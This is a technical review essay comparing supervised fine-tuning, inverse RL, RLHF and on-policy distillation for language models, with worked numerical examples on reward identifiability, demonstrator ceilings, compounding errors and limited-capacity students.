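$$\tilde r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

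If fine-tuning made a response three times as likely, that response's reward is $\ln3$. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model further to maximise this reward. The method doesn't train a reward model, and PPO can use any prompts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on one instruction dataset, Tulu-v2-mix, and ran PPO on prompts from another, UltraFeedback.

In their work on robots, Watson and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy, as DPO does, to find a reward for which the cloned policy is already optimal. They call this reward coherent. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to large robot policies, and argues that the coherent reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward. That follows only if the cloned policy is optimal for the true reward, which is what imitation is meant to achieve.

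Training on a reward can still improve a robot's policy when that policy already maximises the reward in theory. Watson and colleagues design the policy to fall back on a default in unfamiliar states, which makes the reward there zero. In familiar states, demonstrated actions earn a positive reward and other actions earn a negative one. A robot that has drifted into unfamiliar states can therefore earn more by returning to familiar ones and taking the demonstrated actions. A language model can't return to an earlier prefix, so it is doubtful that this benefit carries over to text.

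What PPO adds for a language model depends on the KL penalty. Suppose that for some prompt the base model gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their rewards are $\ln1.6\approx0.47$ and $\ln0.4\approx-0.92$. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and keeps the policy close to the base model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

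With $\beta=1$ the base model's probabilities cancel, and the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself, (0.8, 0.2), so PPO leaves it unchanged. With $\beta=0.5$ the best policy is about (0.94, 0.06), which is further in the direction that SFT moved the base model. The extra training extrapolates from the fine-tuned model and does not recover anything about the demonstrator that SFT missed.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues do not identify the model that their KL penalty refers to. They start PPO from the fine-tuned model, which is also the usual choice of reference in RLHF, while Watson and colleagues allow either the default policy or the cloned one. The choice affects how far the policy extrapolates, as the probability of response A shows:

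| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Penalty keeps policy near base model | Penalty keeps policy near fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.98% |

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues set the penalty to 0.2 or 0.5, so the exact optimum lies well beyond the fine-tuned model with either reference. Their training probably stopped long before reaching it, because they used two or three passes and a learning rate at least 20 times smaller than for SFT.

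The same conclusion holds for new prompts. The reward is computed from the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to responses, and the model assigns these for every prompt, including ones it has never seen. With $\beta=1$ and the base model as reference, the best policy on a new prompt is again the fine-tuned model. A separately trained reward model might generalise to new prompts differently from the policy, but a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities can't.

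Extrapolation could still improve the model if the demonstrator meant to write A every time and sometimes slipped, or if SFT stopped before it had moved the model far enough. But it makes the model worse if the demonstrator had good reason to choose B a fifth of the time. The reward also doesn't separate changes in quality from changes in style, so optimizing it exaggerates any mannerism that fine-tuning introduced.

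This kind of extrapolation amplifies the change that fine-tuning made, rather than the fine-tuned model's existing preference. Suppose the base model had given A a probability of 0.9 and fine-tuning had reduced it to 0.8. Squaring the fine-tuned model's probabilities and rescaling them would raise A to 0.94. Self-Rewarding PPO with $\beta=0.5$ and the base model as reference would lower it to 0.64, because fine-tuning had made A less likely. Amplifying the change is an advantage if the demonstrations were good.

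In an early version of the method, each token received its own log ratio as a reward, and the model learned to write increasingly long responses. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues noticed that almost every token had a non-negative reward. Something like this is expected, because when the fine-tuned model writes the text, the average reward at any position is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the base model's, which is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to get a higher total reward. A penalty for moving away from the base model would cancel this exactly with $\beta=1$, but a weaker one would not.

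They fixed the problem by giving the whole reward at the end token. Each response's total reward stays the same, since the token rewards add up to the same log ratio, so the improvement must come from how PPO assigns credit to individual tokens. The objective still includes the incentive to write long responses.

The method needs the same resources as SFT followed by PPO. The PPO stage trains a policy and a critic, and runs the frozen fine-tuned and base models to compute rewards. The method depends heavily on the quality of these two frozen models. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues warn that the reward generalises poorly if SFT has overfitted or the base model is small.

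| Method | Text it samples in training | What it learns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating inverse RL | The policy's responses, in each round | A reward model and a policy | The reward model can judge text unlike its training data |
| GAIL | The policy's responses, continually | A discriminator and a policy | The discriminator keeps giving useful guidance as the policy changes |
| Inverse soft-Q learning | None in the offline version | A policy whose logits also serve as values | Linking neighbouring positions helps the network generalise |
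| SPIN | The model's responses to demonstration prompts, in each round | A policy | Every demonstration is better than the model's own response |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | The policy's responses, on any prompts | A fine-tuned model, then a further-trained policy and a critic | SFT moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough |

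## The case that comparisons say what demonstrations cannot

Behaviour cloning and inverse RL both aim to reproduce the demonstrator. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) consider that target too low, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. They propose training a reward model on people's judgements of what a system does, then training the system to maximise that reward. For language models, this approach became RLHF.

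Inverse RL and RLHF both usually train on the model's own responses, which reduces the mismatch between training and use. But removing that mismatch can only bring the model up to the demonstrator's level. RLHF also adds judgements of quality, which give it a way to surpass the demonstrator.

How far RLHF can improve on the demonstrator depends on the demonstrator's quality and the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the learned reward is always within $\delta$ of a response's true quality. The policy that maximises the learned reward scores at least as well on it as the truly best policy does. Each of those two scores can be off by $\delta$, so the trained policy falls short of the best by at most $2\delta$. It is certain to beat a demonstrator who falls short by more than that. If the best answers deserve 9 out of 10 and the demonstrator averages 8, a reward model with errors of up to 0.4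 guarantees an improvement, but one with errors of up to 1 does not. RLHF therefore has the most to offer when the demonstrations are mediocre and the reward model is accurate. Developers who pay for excellent demonstrations leave less room for improvement, and reward models tend to be least accurate on the unusual responses that heavy optimisation produces.

### How firm the demonstrator ceiling is

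*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the ceiling on imitation. If several experts are equally likely to answer any prompt, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's.

The proof assumes that the model samples responses with the probabilities it learned, but developers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose a demonstrator answers one-word questions correctly 60% of the time and the mistakes are spread over many wrong words. A model that learned these probabilities would answer correctly every time at temperature zero.

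Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on records of games between people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from, which the researchers linked to less diverse data.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew as little as 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

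Even an exact imitator of a group can be right more often than any of its members if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and that each field's expert writes 80% of the text in that field while the other writes the rest. On an even mix of legal and medical questions, each expert is right 70% of the time, but an exact imitator of their combined text is right 82% of the time.

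A model that imitates demonstrators has much more difficulty outperforming them when they share the same errors. If 60% of demonstrators believe the same falsehood, a model at temperature zero repeats it every time. Comparisons have their clearest advantage here, because a judge who recognises the falsehood can correct the model.

### Judging and writing

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer requires knowing it, but they expect judging to become easier again if the answer comes with an explanation. They also point out that much of an expert's thinking isn't visible in the expert's actions, so an imitator may never see the step that mattered. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar agree that annotators are often better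 at choosing between responses than at writing them, and conclude that preference data is more practical to collect at scale than demonstrations.

Labellers sometimes need help to compare answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and made it quote its sources because labellers would otherwise have had to research each answer themselves. Comparisons alone were also not enough, because GPT-3 did not know the commands for the text-based browser. People had to demonstrate them before there were any answers worth comparing.

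### What the early RLHF experiments found

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted reward models to them and optimised the policies with PPO. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

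Reducing the mismatch between training and use cannot fully explain this result, because even a perfect imitator would win only half the time against the demonstrations. Low temperature cannot explain the difference between the methods either, because Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all the models at temperature zero. The comparisons probably helped the model surpass its demonstrations.

But the demonstrations were easy to surpass. Reddit users wrote them casually and not to the labellers' criteria. On a separate set of news articles, labellers gave the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of each article 6.23, or 5.68 after adjusting for length. Many of the references came from "highlights" on news sites, which left out points already in the headline or added facts missing from the article. T5, a supervised model, scored 5.92 with summaries almost the same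 length as the references it had learned from, so supervised training alone beat the demonstrations here.

Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford the most informative baseline, a supervised model trained on good demonstrations that took labellers as much time as the comparisons did. Their experiment therefore does not show whether comparisons were the better use of that time.

WebGPT is a fairer test of the ceiling, because its demonstrators and judges used very similar criteria. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Their best system sampled 64 answers from a cloned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and to the cloned model's answers 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that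 the cloned model alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, although they allow that imitation might pass 50% by producing a less noisy policy. The gain also required much more computation per answer than using the cloned model alone.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for about 33,000, ranking four to nine responses to each comparison prompt. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. This is good evidence that comparisons added something to the demonstrations, especially as Ouyang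 and colleagues had used the reward model to choose the best version of the supervised model. But InstructGPT also had more data and about twelve times as much fine-tuning computation, and the labellers judged it against another model, not against the demonstrators.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time. The figure was 51% for the paper's own method, which fine-tuned GPT-3 on summaries improved using 100 pieces of written feedback. Together, these early experiments make it plausible that RLHF can surpass its demonstrators, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on who the demonstrators were.

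### The missing scale of error

SFT treats all departures from a demonstration alike. Suppose a demonstrator writes "The appointment is on Tuesday", and the model gives that sentence a probability of 0.9. The loss is $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$, whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "Your appointment is on Tuesday" or to "The appointment is on Thursday". Stiennon and colleagues likewise object that the likelihood objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym.

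Comparisons can distinguish the two cases. If raters split evenly over the wording but 95% reject the wrong day, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of 0 for the wording and 2.9 for the day.

That gap measures how reliably raters notice a difference, which isn't always how much the difference matters. If nearly every rater notices a spelling mistake but half miss a wrong drug dose, the fitted reward will penalise the spelling mistake more. A single comparison shows only which response the rater preferred, not by how much.

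Demonstrations can also carry some information about how much better one action is than another. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an expert who always takes the best action doesn't reveal this, but an expert whose choices vary in a regular way does, through how often they take each action. Applying this to text requires assuming that people write better responses more often, but people also repeat phrases out of habit.

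### One demonstrator, many rewards

Inverse RL tries to recover the missing scale by inferring a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards a policy is consistent with when the objective includes a bonus of strength $\beta$ for varied output. For text, their formula gives each token the reward

$$r_t=\beta\log\pi^E(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+v_t-\gamma\,v_{t+1}$$

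where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v_t$ can be any function of the text before token $t$. Every choice of $v$ leads to the same optimal policy, the demonstrator's own. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is simply the demonstrator's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$.

Without a discount, the $v$ terms cancel between neighbouring tokens when we add up the rewards. The total for a response is $\beta\log\pi^E(y\mid x)$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. All the rewards in the family therefore rank responses to a prompt in the same order, from the demonstrator's most probable response to the least. SFT already estimates those probabilities, so under these assumptions recovering the reward adds no information beyond the policy.

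Suppose a demonstrator writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20%. The reward gap that makes this behaviour optimal depends heavily on what we assume about the objective, and each row of the table gives the gap under a different assumption.

| Assumed objective | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 |
| Reward plus a bonus for variety, $\beta=1$ | 1.39 |
| Reward plus a bonus for variety, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.69 |
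| Reward minus a KL penalty, $\beta=1$, with a reference model that writes A 90% of the time | −0.81 |

With the KL penalty, B gets the higher reward because the demonstrator chose it twice as often as the reference model does. The 80:20 split is optimal in every row, so we could not learn which row is right from more demonstrations of the same kind. The choice of row would still matter for best-of-N sampling, which would select A under the rewards with a variety bonus and B under the reward with the KL penalty. A rater who saw both responses could say which was better.

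Demonstrations constrain the reward even less on outcomes the demonstrator never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that rewards can also change on any outcome that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the family, but such a convention adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

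Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward but two sufficiently different transition rules can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, observing a driver on both dry and icy roads might be enough. Ordinary text generation has only one transition rule, so this method can't be used. For the same reason, language models have less need of a reward that still holds when the transition rule changes.

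Some researchers consider the link between rewards and log-probabilities useful. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, when future rewards are not discounted, SFT optimises the same objective as a form of inverse soft-Q learning, and it extracts a token-level reward from the fine-tuned model for further RL. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related result for any model trained on next-token prediction, provided the training text is close to optimal. Such a reward may make RL easier, but it comes entirely from the policy's own outputs.

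A separately trained reward network may differ from the log-probability because it has limited capacity and may generalise differently. Zeng, Viano and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their inverse RL reward model, trained without human preference labels, outperformed both the SFT model's log-probability and the implicit reward of a SPIN model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues also argue that demonstrations are more useful than conventional wisdom suggests. The log-probability is a weak baseline, however, because it falls with every added token and so favours short responses.

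Stiennon and colleagues also found that the supervised model's log-probability was a weak predictor of which summaries people prefer. On pairs of summaries from their RLHF models, it agreed with labellers no more than 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Reward models trained on comparisons agreed 62% of the time. The log-probability stopped being informative once the summaries were better than those the supervised model had learned from.

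### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Inverse RL fits a reward that makes the demonstrations look sensible, so it can treat an error as a goal. Suppose a doctor never asks about allergies when writing advice. The doctor may have forgotten, or may think the question unnecessary. A reward fitted to the advice will give lower scores to responses that include the question, and a policy trained on that reward will learn to leave it out.

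To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how the doctor makes mistakes. Leike and colleagues note that the reward is identifiable if the person is fully rational and the learner can choose which tasks to set. Researchers can relax the rationality assumption somewhat, but they cannot solve the problem without some assumption about how people err, because a different goal pursued with different mistakes can always explain the same behaviour.

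A reviewer who compares advice with and without the question may choose the safer version, even if they couldn't write either one. But reviewers make mistakes too, and a reward model turns those mistakes into goals in the same way. InstructGPT often hedged at length when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. Comparisons help most when reviewers make different mistakes from the people who write the demonstrations, which is harder to arrange when the same contractors do both jobs.

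### Ranked demonstrations and noisy comparisons

Supporters of inverse RL can reply that a restricted reward can extrapolate beyond flawed demonstrations. Suppose people write summaries that cover one, two or three of an article's four key points, and a developer ranks the fuller ones higher. If the reward must be proportional to the number of key points covered, the ranking implies that it rises with coverage, so a summary covering all four scores highest even though nobody wrote one. An unrestricted reward could fit the same ranking and give that summary any score. The example does not show whether real rewards are simple enough to extrapolate this way.

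T-REX, a 2019 method that Sun and van der Schaar cite, learns a reward from ranked demonstrations in this way. It can surpass the demonstrators, but a ranking is a set of comparisons, so its success partly supports the case for comparisons. The restriction also has to be the right one, because if the fuller summaries were also longer, a reward for length would fit the ranking equally well and lead to padded summaries.

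Comparisons have the same weakness. When people improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

Preference data is noisy too. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time in both the summarisation and InstructGPT projects. If every pair has a right answer and labellers err independently at the same rate, each label is right about 84% of the time and carries roughly a third of a bit of information. A demonstration contains far more information, but much of it concerns wording. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the cost.

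Optimisation makes the remaining errors more serious. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to score progressively higher on an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

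## Whether errors compound, or the student is too small

The usual argument for inverse RL starts with drift, which happens when a cloned model makes one odd choice and then has to continue text unlike its training data. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) links this to the repetition and gibberish that language models sometimes produce. If a model has a probability $\epsilon$ at each step of picking a token the demonstrator would never pick, it avoids such tokens for $n$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is about 37% for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$. SFT gives the model no guidance for the other 63% of responses, because its data contain no text that has gone wrong in this way.

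Zhang, Gai and colleagues argue that drift matters less for language models than whether the student can reproduce the teacher's output. If they are right, supporters of inverse RL need to show that it helps a student too small to do so, rather than that it teaches the student to recover from drift.

### Recovery in text that only grows

Practising on its own mistakes helps a model only if it can do something useful after a mistake. DAgger's bound on the lost reward is proportional to $\mu H\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A language model can only add to its text, so a false claim stays in the response even if the expert takes over. If the grader fails the response because of that claim, $\mu$ is the whole reward, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

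The objection is weaker for long reasoning. A model that works through a problem before answering can catch a mistake and try again, and a verifier that checks only the final answer won't penalise the mistake. But demonstrations from reasoning models contain such second attempts, so SFT also trains on examples of recovery.

Cundy and Ermon change the task instead. They give the model a backspace action that deletes the last token, so it can return to an earlier state. Ordinary text contains no deletions, so they insert random wrong tokens into some training sequences and follow each with a backspace. Their loss is related to inverse soft-Q learning and also uses responses sampled from the model.

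SequenceMatch fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases, and the resulting model answered more accurately than both likelihood-trained baselines. Without mistakes inserted into the training data, the improvement was small. When given partial answers with wrong digits, the model deleted those digits in all four printed examples, though it did not always reach the right answer. On web text, the evidence that the backspace itself helps is weaker. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, rose from 0.85 with likelihood training to 0.91 with the full method. Likelihood training with backspaces scored only 0.84, so the ability to delete was not enough without the new loss.

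### A teacher that the student can copy

Foster and colleagues' theorem predicts that drift will do little harm when the student can represent the teacher, and Zhang and colleagues tested this. They trained a base model with RL against a verifier and used the result as the teacher. They then trained two students from the same base model, one by SFT on the teacher's responses and one by on-policy distillation. Because the teacher started as the same model as the students, they can represent it. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response, the teacher computes its probabilities for that text, and training reduces the reverse KL between the two models.

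For two of the three tasks, they also ran SFT with an expert that they considered beyond the student.

| Task | Student | Expert beyond the student |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The correct solutions in the dataset |
| GSM8K: school word problems | Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT on reasoning text | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR: competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

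On all three tasks, SFT on the RL-trained expert's responses matched the expert. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. Responses in the DeepScaleR training could run to 8,192 tokens, which left plenty of room for errors to compound.

SFT fell well short with the other experts. A student trained on responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of GSM8K problems, did not come close to that score. It also forgot more, losing over 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most 0.5 when it learned from the RL-trained expert. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training, students of the RL-trained expert again matched it, while the student trained on the dataset's solutions did much worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute poor generalisation and forgetting to the text used for SFT, whereas other researchers had attributed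 them to SFT itself.

This is good evidence that length alone does not make cloning fail, but weaker evidence about why the other experts were harder to learn from. An expert made by training the student with RL also writes much like the student, so the comparison changes both whether the student can represent the expert and how unfamiliar the expert's text is. Nobody has shown that a 3-billion-parameter model cannot represent good answers to school word problems. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five expert responses per question, so their experiment provides little evidence about scarce demonstrations, where supporters of inverse RL expect the largest gains.

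### What demonstrations can leave out

A student that cannot copy its teacher may still solve the same problems. Zhang and colleagues compared the very large DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its output, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of responses containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5. Bounds based on the distance between two models' responses, like the one behind Foster and colleagues' theorem, therefore greatly overestimate how much worse such a student performs than its teacher.

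The student does need to find out which of the responses within its reach are good, and demonstrations may not contain that information. Let $V$ be a policy's average reward, between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy the student can represent. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any learner given only $N$ demonstrations, there is a problem on which

$$1-\mathbb E[V(\hat\pi)]\;\gtrsim\;\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\},\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^E(y\mid x)}$$

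even though both the expert and $\pi^*$ earn the full reward. The coefficient $C$ is large when the expert rarely writes the responses that the student ought to learn. If the student can represent a perfect expert, $\pi^*$ can be the expert itself and $C$ is 1.

A version of their construction shows where the bound comes from. Suppose there are 72 equally common questions, each with three possible responses. The first is correct, but the student can't write it, perhaps because it skips steps the student needs. The student can write either of the other two, and only one of them is correct. The expert writes the first response 99% of the time and the other correct one 1% of the time, so $C=100$. The student has $2^{72}$ possible policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 50.

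With 10,000 demonstrations, each question comes up about 139 times. The chance that the useful response never appears in those demonstrations is $0.99^{139}$, or about 25%. When it doesn't appear, the learner has to guess between two responses, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. If the expert had written the useful response half the time, the learner would almost certainly have got everything right. These error rates don't depend on the length of the responses.

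On-policy distillation avoids the problem because the teacher scores the student's own responses. The student writes one of its two responses to a question, and the teacher gives it a probability of either 0.01 or 0, so one query per question is enough. If questions arrive at random, covering all 72 would take about 350 queries on average.

Inverse RL on the fixed dataset can generate both responses any number of times, but it cannot query the expert about them. Its reward comes from the demonstrations, and if neither response appears there, nothing distinguishes the two. The bound therefore applies to inverse RL as much as to SFT, unless a restriction on the possible rewards, of the kind Joshi and colleagues study, lets a demonstration for one question determine the answer to another. Both inverse RL and on-policy distillation train on the student's own text, but the success of distillation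 is not evidence for inverse RL, because distillation can query the teacher about that text.

The bound limits what any method can learn when useful responses are missing from the data, so it does not favour SFT. When useful responses are present but rare, a method that ignores the responses the student cannot write might make better use of the useful ones than SFT, which is trained to cover every response.

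### When a teacher's scores help

A teacher's probabilities reflect more than correctness. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a response into three parts:

$$\log\pi^E(y\mid x)=\alpha\,r(x,y)+h(x,y)+b(x)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\alpha$ is its weight in the score, $b$ depends only on the prompt, and $h$ is everything else, such as a preference for short answers. Suppose the student's average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best any student could get, and no student with such a score beats $\pi^*$ on $h$ by more than $\delta$. Then the student's reward is at most $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below that of $\pi^*$. If being correct adds 10 to the score and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5, the student loses at most 0.1 in reward. If $\delta$ is 5 instead, it could lose up to 0.55.

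$\delta$ can be small either because the teacher's score tracks correctness closely or because the student can't act on the part of the score that doesn't. For example, the score may favour short solutions, but if every student that solves the problems needs long ones, that bias hardly affects which student scores best.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. A point earns a reward of 1 if it lies on or above the horizontal axis. Every policy is a round normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, so policies differ only in their centres. The KL divergence between two policies is half the squared distance between their centres. The expert's centre is $(-2,2)$. One student's centre can be anywhere on the vertical axis, and the other's can be anywhere on the line $y=x$.

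| Student's centre | Closest point to the expert | KL divergence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the vertical axis | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.977 |
| On the diagonal | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |

The first student fails to match only the horizontal coordinate, which does not affect the reward. The second can get closer on one coordinate only by getting further away on the other, and it ends up with half its points below the axis. It could also have earned 0.977 by moving to $(2,2)$, but the divergence there is 8, so imitation training moves it elsewhere. Forward and reverse KL are equal for these distributions, so SFT's objective would pick the same two centres. The example shows when imitation suits a limited student, but it does not distinguish on-policy training from training on demonstrations.

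A test with real models had a similar outcome. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by on-policy distillation from each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The estimated bound on lost reward was also much smaller for the Skywork teacher. However, they had to check the answers of 162 saved versions of the student to compute this bound, so it explains the difference between the two teachers after the fact and would not yet help a developer choose one.

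Later work supports the general idea. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, and that a better predictor of success is whether the teacher's token-level signal separates the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Using a larger teacher is not enough either. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications of programs, reports no improvement from distilling a 27-billion-parameter teacher into a 9-billion-parameter student. Both models had trained on the same data, and the teacher's signal carried little information about which of the student's attempts succeeded.

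On-policy distillation also teaches students to recover from errors poorly. When the student's text contains an error, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue that text, which may mean continuing the error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) finds that training on these probabilities moves the student closer to the teacher without making it more accurate, and can reinforce the error.

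Agents have better prospects, because an agent that has made a bad move can often try a different one. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) finds unresolved errors in 83–85% of training examples built on the student's past actions, compared with 14–19% of those built on the teacher's, so the student's history offers many more chances for correction. But the teacher has to be free to choose the next action. When it had to finish an action that an 8-billion-parameter student had half written, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80% to 56%.

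### Who writes the text, and what the teacher reveals

On-policy distillation differs from SFT in that it trains on text generated by the student and uses the teacher's next-token probabilities. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) considers these two differences separately for students that cannot represent the teacher. When the teacher's probabilities are available for every possible next token, teacher-generated text supports the same optimal rate of learning as student-generated text, even when the aim is to minimise reverse KL.

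If the teacher provides only the probability of the token written, training on student-written text can require far more samples than training on the teacher's own text. A student that never tries a token gets no signal that the teacher favours it, whereas the teacher's text would include that token often. These guarantees require the teacher to give some probability to everything the student might write, so they don't cover the example with 72 questions, where the teacher gives the wrong response zero probability.

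Liu and colleagues also show that common forms of on-policy distillation can get stuck. These methods compare candidate students on text written by earlier versions of the student. A good candidate may lose to a worse one because it does badly on passages it would never have written. Their remedy gives less weight to passages the candidate would rarely write.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy feedback does not require repeated on-policy updates. In their proof, the student samples responses once, from the base model, and the teacher scores them. The base model must already write good responses often enough for some to appear in the sample. In the theory, the benefit comes from the teacher's scores for responses the student can already produce.

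Sriraman and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of on-policy distillation to noise in the teacher. They point to reports that it beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture, which is hard to explain by the student being too small. In their experiments with an uncorrupted teacher, SFT was competitive. When they corrupted a fifth of the teacher's choices in a modular addition task, or sampled its GSM8K solutions at a temperature of 4, their own version of on-policy distillation clearly beat SFT. A temperature of 4 makes text far more random than a developer would normally want, so the experiment shows that noise can produce this advantage, but not that it explains the gains people see in practice. The two groups agree that SFT does well when the teacher is free of noise and the student can represent it.

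### Inverse RL for a student that must make mistakes

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, provides the strongest theoretical support for inverse RL with a limited student. A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and by acting in the environment it can find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

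Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating a reward and training the student on it, and starts the student's attempts from states the expert reached. For text, this would mean giving the student the first half of a demonstration and letting it write the rest. They warn that a limited student may never reach such states by itself. A humanoid robot may learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point, and a small language model might finish a proof after a clever substitution it would never have found. They therefore recommend also starting from states the student can reach.

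They prove that the loss due to the student's limits then grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. This requires that the true reward is among those considered, and that the student can improve its policy almost as much as an unrestricted learner could, whichever of those rewards is the true one. In the example with 72 questions, the second condition fails if the possible rewards include one that only the expert's usual response earns. They note that without some such structure, no algorithm can guarantee success in a reasonable number of interactions.

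The experiments are on control and locomotion tasks, and part of the argument is weaker for text. The state that follows a token is known in advance, because it is the text so far with that token added. Only how bad the resulting text is remains to be estimated, and this depends on a reward learned from the demonstrations.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, also studied students too small to copy the expert, and found that consulting the expert was not enough by itself. In four control tasks, they trained students with 2 to 64 neurons per layer to imitate an expert network with two layers of 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the student shrank, even though DAgger consults the expert about the learner's own states. The method that kept performing well combined such consultation with a value function,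 which estimates the reward the expert would go on to earn after each action.

A value function can be much simpler than a policy, since it doesn't have to represent how the expert chooses among equally good actions. But Viano and colleagues prove that a student that can represent only the expert's value function cannot, in general, learn efficiently from recorded demonstrations alone. The student has to consult the expert, which inverse RL does not do. Viano and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for language models.

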